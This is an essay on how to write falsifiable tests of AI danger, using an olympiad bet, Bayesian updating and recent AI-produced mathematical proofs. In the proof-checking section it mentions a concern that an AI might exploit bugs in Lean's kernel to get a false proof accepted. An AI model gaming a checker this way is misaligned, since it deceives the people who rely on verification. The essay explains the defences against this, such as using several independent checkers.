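# Falsifiable tests for when generative AI should count as dangerous: new theorems, bestsellers and historical scholarship

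## How to write a criterion that can fail

People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can ask each other what they would have to see to change their minds. Possible answers include an AI that proves a new theorem, writes a bestseller or does historical research as well as an expert. Someone who says "I will worry when AI writes a great book" has named a marker, an observable achievement that would count as a sign of danger. To turn it into a criterion, the speaker must specify what the AI must do, how much people may help, what counts as new, who judges, by when, and how much the result will change the speaker's belief. If the speaker leaves any of these out, both sides can later say the result supports them.

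A bet about mathematics shows how much work it takes to write a criterion that can fail. In November 2021 two researchers of AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky, who won the bet, put it at 16% or more.

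### From a remark to a criterion

"Great book" could mean a novel, a cookbook or forty good pages. Christiano faced a similar ambiguity in a side prediction about the contest's "hardest problem". People can disagree about which problem was hardest after seeing the exam, so Christiano fixed a rule beforehand. The hardest problem would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case it would be problem 3. Commenters still found loopholes in both this prediction and the gold prediction. One former silver medallist noted that the 2015 exam had two geometry problems and several others open to brute computation. A dedicated program might have scored 35 of the 42 points that year without being able to solve the final problem, which was combinatorics. A book can also succeed through shortcuts, such as a famous name on the cover,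 and whoever words the task should rule out those unrelated to the danger being tested.

Conditions can also be too strict. The IMO Grand Challenge, whose rules Christiano borrowed, required the AI to be open-source before the contest began. Yudkowsky objected that this requirement could produce a "no" even if the technical capability existed. A similar wager, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, drops it. Requiring a book to be "published by a major house" would be the same mistake, since a publisher might refuse a machine-written manuscript for legal reasons.

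A test for an AI-written bestseller needs a limit on human help, because without one nobody can tell whose achievement the book is. An editor who asks for two hundred drafts, keeps the best chapters and rewrites the ending has done a good part of an author's work, even if the AI typed every sentence. Limits are easier to set for a mathematics contest, where the test can copy the exam's rules. According to an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, OpenAI ran its model on the 2025 International Math Olympiad problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools and no internet. A prediction market on the same contest, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, allowed formal notation as well as ordinary language, so a person could translate the questions for the machine without voiding the result. Either rule is defensible if the parties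 agree on it early.

An AI can also succeed because it has seen the answer before, a problem known as contamination. This came up in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, where traders argued over whether a gold-level score by OpenAI's o3 on the 2024 problems would count. One trader thought it would not, because the terms covered only an AI built before the contest. Another was ready to accept the score if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems. Requiring the AI to predate the contest is the better safeguard, since a model cannot have memorised problems published after it was built. Writing a novel involves no dated set of problems, so a criterion for novels has to test originality by searching for borrowed passages and plots, with a threshold for how much borrowing is allowed.

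Literature also lacks a marking scheme, so a book test depends more on its judges. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, and a score became final only when all three agreed. The market on the bet left the verdict to the bettors and would resolve to "yes" if either of them acknowledged success. This favoured Yudkowsky, who stood to win and could have settled the matter alone, though Christiano confirmed the result. The $500 wager had an outsider, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, ready to adjudicate if the two sides disagreed. Judges of a book also need to read blind, because readers who know which text came from a machine may treat it more leniently or more harshly.

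A criterion with no deadline can be met but never failed, because the result could always come later. A deadline can also be ambiguous. Christiano traced most of the confusion in the market on the bet to two deadlines in the original exchange, "by the end of 2025" and before the 2025 olympiad, which was held in July. A model finished that September would have met only the first.

A criterion should also state in advance how each result would change beliefs. Christiano wrote before the result that an AI gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to 40%. It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. A bronze or silver would change neither. The post also lists questions on which the bet had little bearing, such as whether progress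 is continuous in crowded fields. This was wise, because when the market resolved, one commenter admitted to having lost track of the worldviews behind the disagreement.

With everything in place, the remark about the great book might read:

> By 31 December 2028 an AI system will write a novel of at least 60,000 words from a prompt of at most 200 words. No person will edit the text or choose among drafts. A search will find no passage of more than 30 words shared with an earlier book, and no judge will recognise the plot. Five judges approved by both sides will read it blind alongside nine novels from that year's Booker Prize longlist, and at least three of them will rank it in the top half. If this happens, I will raise my probability that AI causes a catastrophe (at least a million deaths) before 2050 from 2% to about 6%. If it does not happen by the deadline, I will lower that probability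 to about 0.3%.

The thresholds are a matter of taste. The three percentages have to fit together, and most people's first guesses at them probably would not.

### Why nobody can test "AI is dangerous" directly

These criteria test for achievements such as a novel, although the worry is about a catastrophe. Such indirect tests are hard to avoid, partly because "dangerous", like "fragile", names a disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the puzzle that nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Philosophers also disagree about a glass wrapped in packing material that would protect it from a blow. Some hold that it is still disposed to break when struck and that the packing merely masks this. Others hold that, while wrapped, it is disposed to break only when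 struck *without* the packing. Anyone who calls an AI system dangerous faces the same choice, and should say whether they mean the system with or without its safeguards.

The worry is also about the future. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a hypothetical doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an untested drug may be unsafe, then says the same of 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, laughs at the doctor, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The safe doses didn't refute the doctor, who had only said that the next one might be too much. Years without an AI catastrophe likewise don't rule one out next year, and the one observation that would settle the matter, a catastrophe, would come too late to help.

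People who warn about AI are therefore open to a fair complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. This is Karl Popper's reasonable demand that a claim rule something out. But it applies equally to a confident forecast that all will be well, if the optimist and the pessimist expect the same things of the next few years, because observations that both theories predict support neither.

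Markers are meant to get round this by tying the distant claim to something nearer. The tie consists of further assumptions, so it faces the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A hypothesis implies something observable only when combined with others, such as hypotheses about instruments and surroundings. When a prediction fails, at least one of these hypotheses is false, but the failure alone does not show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives Duhem's own example, an experiment by Foucault that supposedly refuted the theory that light consists of particles by showing that light travels faster in air than in water. The apparatus produced only a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.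 The rest was inference, and Duhem thought that physicists who cared enough could have built a particle theory to fit. Quine went further and held that a person can keep any belief by changing enough of the others.

The novel test assumes that the abilities that would make AI dangerous would also make it a good novelist, that some company will try to have it write a good novel, and that five judges can recognize good prose. If no such novel appears, a worried person can stay worried by rejecting any of these assumptions, and if one does appear, an unworried person can deny that writing good prose is linked to being dangerous.

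It is sometimes right to save a theory from a failed prediction by adding an assumption. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and assumed that there was an unknown planet, and in 1846 their calculations led them to Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit. The move was respectable in both cases because the new assumption could itself be checked. People who write a criterion can do the same by listing their assumptions beside it and saying how to check each one. They might agree, for instance, that if nobody submits a novel by the deadline, the test is void and should neither raise nor lower concern.

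### What would lower concern

A test for danger must be able to lower concern as well as raise it. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) retells the complaint of Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. In those trials, a wicked life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good one, since witches were said to pretend to virtue. Somebody who takes a brilliant AI novel as proof of dangerous power, and a poor one as proof that the machine is hiding its ability, makes the same mistake. So does a sceptic who thinks a poor novel shows that AI is feeble and a brilliant one shows that it merely imitates. The last sentence of the sample criterion is there to prevent this, and the amount by which concern should fall can be calculated.

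### How much a marker should move a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* also calls the Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if one claim is true divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. Here one claim is that AI is on a dangerous course, meaning one that ends in the catastrophe in the sample criterion, and the rival claim is that AI is on a benign course.

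A speaker who gives the dangerous course a 2% probability puts its odds at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. If the novel has a probability of 0.9 of appearing by the deadline on a dangerous course and 0.3 on a benign one, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so seeing the novel changes the odds to 3 to 49. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 3/52, or about 5.8%. If the deadline passes without the novel, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7, so the odds fall to 1 to 343 and the probability to about 0.3%.

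If the 0.9 stays the same but the marker has a probability of only 0.01 on a benign course, the ratio becomes 90, the odds become 90 to 49, and the speaker's estimate rises from 2% to about 65%.

| Probability of the marker if dangerous | If benign | Likelihood ratio when seen | Belief if seen | Belief if absent | Chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 5.8% | 0.3% | 31.2% |
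| 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 65% | 0.2% | 2.8% |

The rows differ only in the benign column. An achievement is evidence of danger to the extent that it would happen less often if AI were harmless, regardless of how impressive it is. A harmless writing tool might one day produce a fine novel, so even an excellent novel is weak evidence.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) works through a medical test with the same likelihoods, 90% and 30%, for a disease that one patient in five has. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 20% to 43%. Two people can agree exactly on a novel's weight as evidence and still reach very different conclusions because they started with very different probabilities.

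A marker's failure to appear by the deadline is strong evidence against the theory that AI is dangerous only if that theory made the marker likely by then. Astral Codex Ten compares a theory that gives a 2% chance of disaster at each of three steps with a theory that gives none. If the two start out equally likely, three steps without disaster lower the probability of the first only to 48.5%. A theory that gave a 90% chance at each step would fall to about 0.1%. Anyone who wants a missing marker to be informative should therefore set the deadline late enough that people who think AI is dangerous expect the marker by then.

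The figures 0.9 and 0.3 are judgements, and the resulting 5.8% is no more precise than they are. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that no model connects findings about present systems to a probability of extinction, whereas COVID forecasters could feed hospital data into models and compare the output with actual deaths. The objection is right about these numbers, but writing them down still helps. Two people who disagree over whether a novel would matter may find that they agree on the 0.9 and differ only over whether the benign figure is nearer 0.3 or 0.01, which is a much narrower question that they can investigate.

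### Why the average must stay put

The last column of the table allows a check on the rest. Yudkowsky calls the principle conservation of expected evidence: the average of the possible later beliefs, each weighted by its chance of coming about, must equal the present belief. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

**P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)**

For the novel, the chance of seeing the marker is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.312. The speaker has a 31.2% chance of ending at 5.8%, which contributes 1.8 percentage points to the average, and a 68.8% chance of ending at 0.3%, which contributes 0.2. The average is therefore 2%, the speaker's starting probability. For the rarer marker, a 2.8% chance of ending at 65% and a 97.2% chance of ending at 0.2% also average to 2%.

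Testing is still useful even though the speaker expects no movement on average, because that average covers both possibilities and only one of them is true. If AI is on a dangerous course, the speaker's expected belief after the novel test is 5.2%; if it is on a benign one, the figure is 1.9%. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* makes the general point that a hypothesis's expected gain in probability when it is true must be offset by its expected loss when it is false.

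The principle also allows a person to predict the direction of a change. Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and who would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. That person's overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. It will probably rise by eight points, which is consistent because there is also a 20% chance that it will fall by 32.

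However, because a probability cannot fall below zero, nobody should think it more than 1/x likely that their probability for a claim will grow x-fold. The chance of it doubling is at most 50%, and the chance of a tenfold rise is at most 10%. Many casual statements about AI break this rule. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2% chance that AI is dangerous and says a great AI novel would raise that to 50%. That would be a 25-fold rise, so they should think such a novel at most 4% likely. If they actually think it 30% likely, their present probability should be at least 0.3 × 50% = 15%, and they should already be worried.

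Carlsmith reports making a mistake of this kind. In an earlier report, he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then, which implied a risk of only about 8% once they existed. He expected to be much more frightened than that when facing such a system, so he concluded that the 5% was too low. This correction depends on trusting the later reaction. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate beforehand.

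## The theorem test: has AI produced new mathematics?

AI systems have proved new theorems, including some that mathematicians had sought for decades. Whether this meets the test depends on what "a new theorem" means, because the phrase covers five achievements of very different difficulty. An AI may formalise a known proof (rewrite it so that a computer can check it), supply a step in a proof that people are building, solve an open problem that somebody gives it, solve a famous open problem or, hardest of all, choose its own question.

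*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math*, an essay from the early days of ChatGPT, distinguishes several of these levels and gives odds for 2030. All three forecasts require publication in a pure mathematics journal "of reasonable quality". The essay gives 95% to a paper whose topic an AI chose, with people writing most of the proofs. It gives 30% to a correct proof written mainly by an AI, with at most minor human corrections. It gives less than 1% to a correct, original paper written entirely by an AI on a topic it chose. The 30% forecast was fairly bold, since ChatGPT at the time often failed a riddle about the price of a bat and a ball.

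These odds imply that AI would help pick topics well before it could be trusted with proofs. The best-known results since then have come in the opposite order.

| Achievement | A clear case | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Formalising a known proof | Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | The original proof |
| Supplying a step | A lemma about quantum computing, September 2025 | The problem, the rest of the proof and several corrections |
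| Solving an open problem | Four results with GPT-5, November 2025 | The problems, expert guidance and checking |
| Solving a famous problem | The unit distance problem, May 2026 | The problem and checking |
| Choosing the question | None yet | |

### Formalising a known proof

A formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that people could in theory check such a proof by hand, but it has so many steps that they leave the work to software. The software used for most of the results below is Lean, a language in which mathematicians write definitions and proofs as code. It comes with a large shared library of established mathematics called Mathlib.

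Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, estimated that writing this code by hand takes five to ten times as long as writing the ordinary proof. Six months later, an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that this was the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges. The model followed a 1995 account of the original argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, whereas Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, had been formalising a more modern proof.

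All the main ideas were therefore human, so the result should not count as a new theorem. It still matters to the test because an AI that can write formal proofs can also submit its own discoveries to a mechanical check, so people don't have to take a long and unfamiliar argument on trust.

### Supplying a step

*The QMA Singularity* (Aaronson, September 2025) describes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson's first paper in which an AI supplied a key technical step. He and Freek Witteveen were studying QMA, a class of problems in which a quantum computer checks a proposed answer and has some chance of error. A recent method could make one kind of error "doubly exponentially" small, and they wanted to prove that no other method of the same general type could do better. They reduced this to showing that the largest eigenvalue of a large matrix E(θ), which varies with a number θ,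 could not start near 0 and then spend a long time extremely close to 1.

Aaronson put the question to GPT-5 Thinking, which gave a confident wrong answer after five minutes. He explained the mistake and the model tried again. After a few such rounds, within half an hour, it suggested looking at this function:

**Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1 / (1 − λᵢ(θ))**

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix. If any of them is close to 1, its denominator is close to 0 and the sum is very large, so this single quantity shows how near the largest eigenvalue is to 1. The sum is also a ratio of polynomials whose degree Aaronson and Witteveen could control, which allowed them to finish the proof. Aaronson thought they would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two.

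Readers soon pointed out that the function was not new. Specialists in random matrices use it routinely, and a well-known argument in computer science uses it for nearly the same purpose. Another reader, Phillip Harris, proposed a different function that seemed to simplify the proof and settle one of the paper's open problems. The model had probably recognised that a tool from one field would work in another, as mathematicians often do. Whether this counts as contamination depends on the wording of the test. The theorem was new, so the result meets a criterion that requires help with a new theorem, but not one that requires a new idea.

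### Solving problems that people set

Two months later, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) reported four new results in mathematics in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. The results concerned problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, algorithms that must act before they have seen all their data, patterns in tree-shaped networks, and networks that change over time. The human authors verified the results and called them "modest in scope". They also warned that the model could make mistakes confidently and then defend them.

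The same collection contains a careful test for contamination. It concerned gradient descent, a method that seeks the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. A recent paper examined how large the steps could be while ensuring that the heights along the way traced a convex curve. Its first version proved that steps up to 1/L were safe and that steps above 1.75/L might not be, where L measures how abruptly the slope can change. A second version closed the gap by proving that steps up to 1.75/L were safe. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the result. In about 18 minutes, it proved that steps up to 1.5/L were safe.

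Bubeck had good grounds to rule out copying. The paper was too recent to be in the training data, the model's reasoning log contained no web search, and its proof differed from the one in the paper's second version. He estimated that some experts could have found such a proof in hours but most would have needed days.

Another experiment shows how hard it can be to define what counts as help. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, and the model wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, he first posed an easier version of the problem, in flat space, and then repeated the original question. The model then found the symmetries. Lupsasca had given it no part of the answer, but he knew that the easier problem was related. Anyone setting a strict criterion would have to decide whether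 to allow such a warm-up.

The need for this kind of guidance soon shrank. In a 2026 blog post, Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote that GPT-5.5 Pro had produced "a piece of PhD-level research in an hour or so" without serious mathematical input from him. The mathematician whose work the model had extended read and confirmed the results. Gowers thought this affected the training of new PhD students, because supervisors often start them on gentle problems of the kind AI can now solve.

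AI companies then began to release results in bulk. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten, each with a Lean proof and all on problems that had been open for at least a decade, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error; none of the three had Lean code.

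### Solving famous problems

If a test leaves "famous" undefined, people can always decide after a problem is solved that it was obscure. One list of problems was published before AI solved any problem on it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, published a "Top 10" on 16 April 2026 to show that Erdős's problems were not all trivial. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had solved one of the ten.

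This was the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. A line of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a suitably scaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the number could never grow much faster than n, with an upper limit of n^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows. The model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014.

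The construction starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole. Erdős kept this number system fixed and let the grid grow. The model instead kept the size bound fixed and moved through increasingly complicated number systems. Adding a number of length 1 to a point moves it exactly one unit, so a system with many such numbers produces many unit distances. Existing theory guarantees that suitable systems exist. Sawin explains that specialists were unlikely to think of this because the natural generalisation within any one number system only reproduces Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that changing systems will help.

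People contributed very little to the discovery. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model and two others verified the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) state in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with the help of another AI tool. The blog raised the question of whether to call the proof AI-generated or AI-assisted, and "AI-generated" seems right. Only two months earlier Klowden and Tao had written that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a completely autonomous AI.

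The mathematicians who wrote the remarks disagreed about how hard the problem had been. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the AI's. Nobody had a reason to assemble them, since nearly everyone thought the conjecture was true. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems and failed. He had thought of making the systems steadily more complicated but found the idea intimidating, and he warned that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. His experience counts against Wood's view, though he worked alone and briefly, while she was describing a group of experts with more time.

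Gowers suggested making such disputes more precise by measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. An expert could try every possible hint of k bits, so the measure has to be something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to complete the proof given the hints. For the unit distance problem, the first hint is "look for a counterexample", which takes about one bit, or somewhat more because it is so surprising. A later hint is to try number systems of increasing complexity. Gowers guessed that the whole series would be fairly short. He also found a counterexample less unsettling than a proof would have been, because a computer might find a counterexample by luck after trying many things.

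That reservation no longer held by September, when an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts this as the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger version of the result on 20 November.

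The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. If so, there is a limit to how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's model, and the human share of the work was much larger than in the unit distance problem. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises his account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that the collaboration took months and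 argues that current AI could not have done it alone.

In the blog post on PhD-level research, Gowers had imagined a mathematician who solves a major problem by usefully guiding an AI that does the technical work and has the main ideas. He doubted that people would consider this a major achievement by the mathematician. Alpöge's case is less clear-cut, because some of his guidance was mathematical. The Riemann proof would pass a test that allows human guidance but fail one that excludes human ideas. Although it was the year's most celebrated result, it is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do by itself than the result on the unit distance problem, which few people outside mathematics had heard of.

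The next result, three days later, was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up products of entries, but only the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can calculate the determinant quickly even for a large table. Since the late 1970s computer scientists had suspected that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. In a November 2026 post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of this, both with Lean versions. A lucky search cannot produce a result like this, because the proof has to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of.

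### How to check a proof that nobody has read

The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean code without an ordinary paper. Alpöge said three days later that the claim of a 250,000-page written version, which some commentators had repeated, was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026). He also admitted that the code was full of rubbish, but said that it compiled. Other people established within a day that the proof was correct, without having to follow the argument.

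They applied four checks that Buzzard had set out on Xena the week before. The first is whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by it. Klowden and Tao show that if the software counts zero as a natural number, an AI can "refute" Fermat's Last Theorem by setting one of the numbers to zero, and the refutation will pass every mechanical test. This was less of a risk for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already written and vetted the statement in Mathlib. The second check is whether the code compiles. Dozens of people then carried out this check, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

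The third check is whether the code proves that exact statement. In a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard wrote that of 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" might easily have assumed it did. For the Riemann proof, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code matched the one in Mathlib.

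The last check is whether the software that accepts the proof can be trusted. Lean approves each proof with a small program called its kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI systems became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that a short burst of bug discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers followed. People began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. The remedy was to run several checkers written by different people. Two of those used on the Riemann proof, including Breitner's own, come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false argument.

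A proof checker cannot show that a theorem is new. AI search tools have found solutions to supposedly open problems in obscure publications, so a problem is sometimes considered open only because people had forgotten the answer. Klowden and Tao report that Tao helped to organise an effort to record on a public website what these tools had found about each open problem, but the tools then began to rely on those records as authoritative and became worse at finding anything new. A search for earlier proofs should therefore include people who know the field, and it should look for earlier ideas as well as earlier theorems. Wood complained that the AI's paper on unit distances failed to cite closely related work. In a human author this would suggest ignorance of that work, but the model had in some sense read everything.

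A checker also cannot show who had the idea, so a judge needs a record of the work: the prompts, the model's reasoning, and any corrections that people made. Bubeck and colleagues published many of their conversations with GPT-5. OpenAI released an abridged version of its model's reasoning on unit distances, in which the model spends most of its effort looking for a counterexample. It also reran its models on the problem with varying amounts of computing power to see how often they succeeded, which shows whether the first success was a fluke. When records are missing or private, people can dispute the origin of even a correct proof. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians were trading rumours about where it had come from, and the company denied the allegations.

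### Scoring the invariant subspace paper

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, rules that send each point of a space to a point in the same space. An operator may keep every point of some smaller part of the space within that part. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates and at least two dimensions, every linear operator has such a part. For decades mathematicians had asked whether the same is true in Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional setting, for every linear operator that is "bounded", meaning that it stretches distances by no more than a fixed factor. The paper constructs a bounded linear operator on Hilbert space that has no such part.

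The essay's 30% forecast can serve as a criterion written in advance, once the parts it leaves open are filled in:

> Before 2030, an AI system will write a correct proof that settles a question mathematicians posed at least ten years earlier. People may choose the question, run the system, check the proof and tidy the wording, but they will contribute no mathematical ideas. A search will find no earlier proof, and a formal version of the new proof will pass a proof checker. A pure mathematics journal of reasonable quality will publish the result.

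The facts in the table come from *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, except for the remark on earlier counterexamples, which is well known in the field.

| Part of the criterion | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Anthropic posted the paper in December 2026 | Met |
| Task | The counterexample settles a question that is decades old | Met |
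| Human help | An internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it | Met |
| Novelty | The question was open; Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples only in other kinds of space | Met |
| Judge | A formal version passed computer proof checkers | Met |
| Journal | The paper is three days old | Not yet |
| Change of belief | The forecast says nothing about danger | Blank |

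Journal publication is the only condition not yet met, and it has little to do with mathematical ability. An editor might reject the paper because its named author is an AI, just as a publisher might reject an AI's novel. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, if a person had submitted it. Anyone who holds to the exact wording of the forecast may fairly wait for publication, but they will learn nothing more about what AI can do by waiting.

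The more important gap is that the essay doesn't mention danger, which is unsurprising in a prediction about the future of mathematics. Anyone who now treats the paper as a marker of danger would be deciding how much it counts after seeing the result.

### Proof without understanding

People have usually taken a hard proof as a sign that its author understands the subject. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer relies on this. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says it introduced new rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions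 in November 2026, compared with about 800 in earlier years.

The increase could have several causes, but a committee would probably ask for a video only if a correct proof no longer showed that its author could explain it. According to *How Will We Judge?*, a November 2026 post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, a group of theory professors has similarly asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and to test how well the candidate understands them.

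These rules are about people who submit AI's proofs, but the same caution applies to the AI. Klowden and Tao warn of "odorless" proofs, which are formally correct but give a reader little sense of why the result is true or where else the method might work. They suggest that being able to explain and defend the process behind a proof is still a usable sign of understanding. The unit distance result does well on that measure. Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the model's reasoning, saw it try many ideas quickly and then pursue the right one methodically. The Riemann proof's seventeen million lines of code provide much less evidence of understanding. Until mathematicians have extracted the ideas, nobody can say how many hints, in Gowers's sense, the proof would need.

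### Choosing the question

People posed all the famous problems above, most of them decades before these AI systems existed. When it announced the unit distance result, OpenAI itself wrote that people "choose the problems that matter". Daniel Litt, another mathematician who commented on that proof, said that a human mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them.

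AI has taken small steps towards the top rung. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the model failed but unexpectedly improved a longstanding bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis. Claude had found a worthwhile problem that nobody had asked it to work on, but the bound was a known target, so the question still came from humans.

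*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* describes an even earlier attempt. Its author asked ChatGPT to invent a new concept in algebra, and the chatbot presented textbook definitions as its own. It came up with the "cohesive ring" only when the author asked for a "fictional" concept. This concept was logically sound and, as far as the author knew, new. The author thought that a strong theorem about such rings might be publishable in a mid-tier journal. The hard part is evidently inventing a question that other people find worth answering, which no proof checker can assess.

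A criterion could rely on what mathematicians do afterwards:

> By the end of 2028 an AI system, asked only to do some interesting mathematics, will pose a question that appears in no earlier work. By the end of 2030 at least ten mathematicians with no ties to the system's developer will have published research on that question.

The question would have to circulate anonymously, since people might take it up merely because a machine had asked it. Gowers expects AI to soon become very good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. If he is right, AI could pass a test like this by its deadline, and the forecast that the essay gave less than a 1% chance could also come true.

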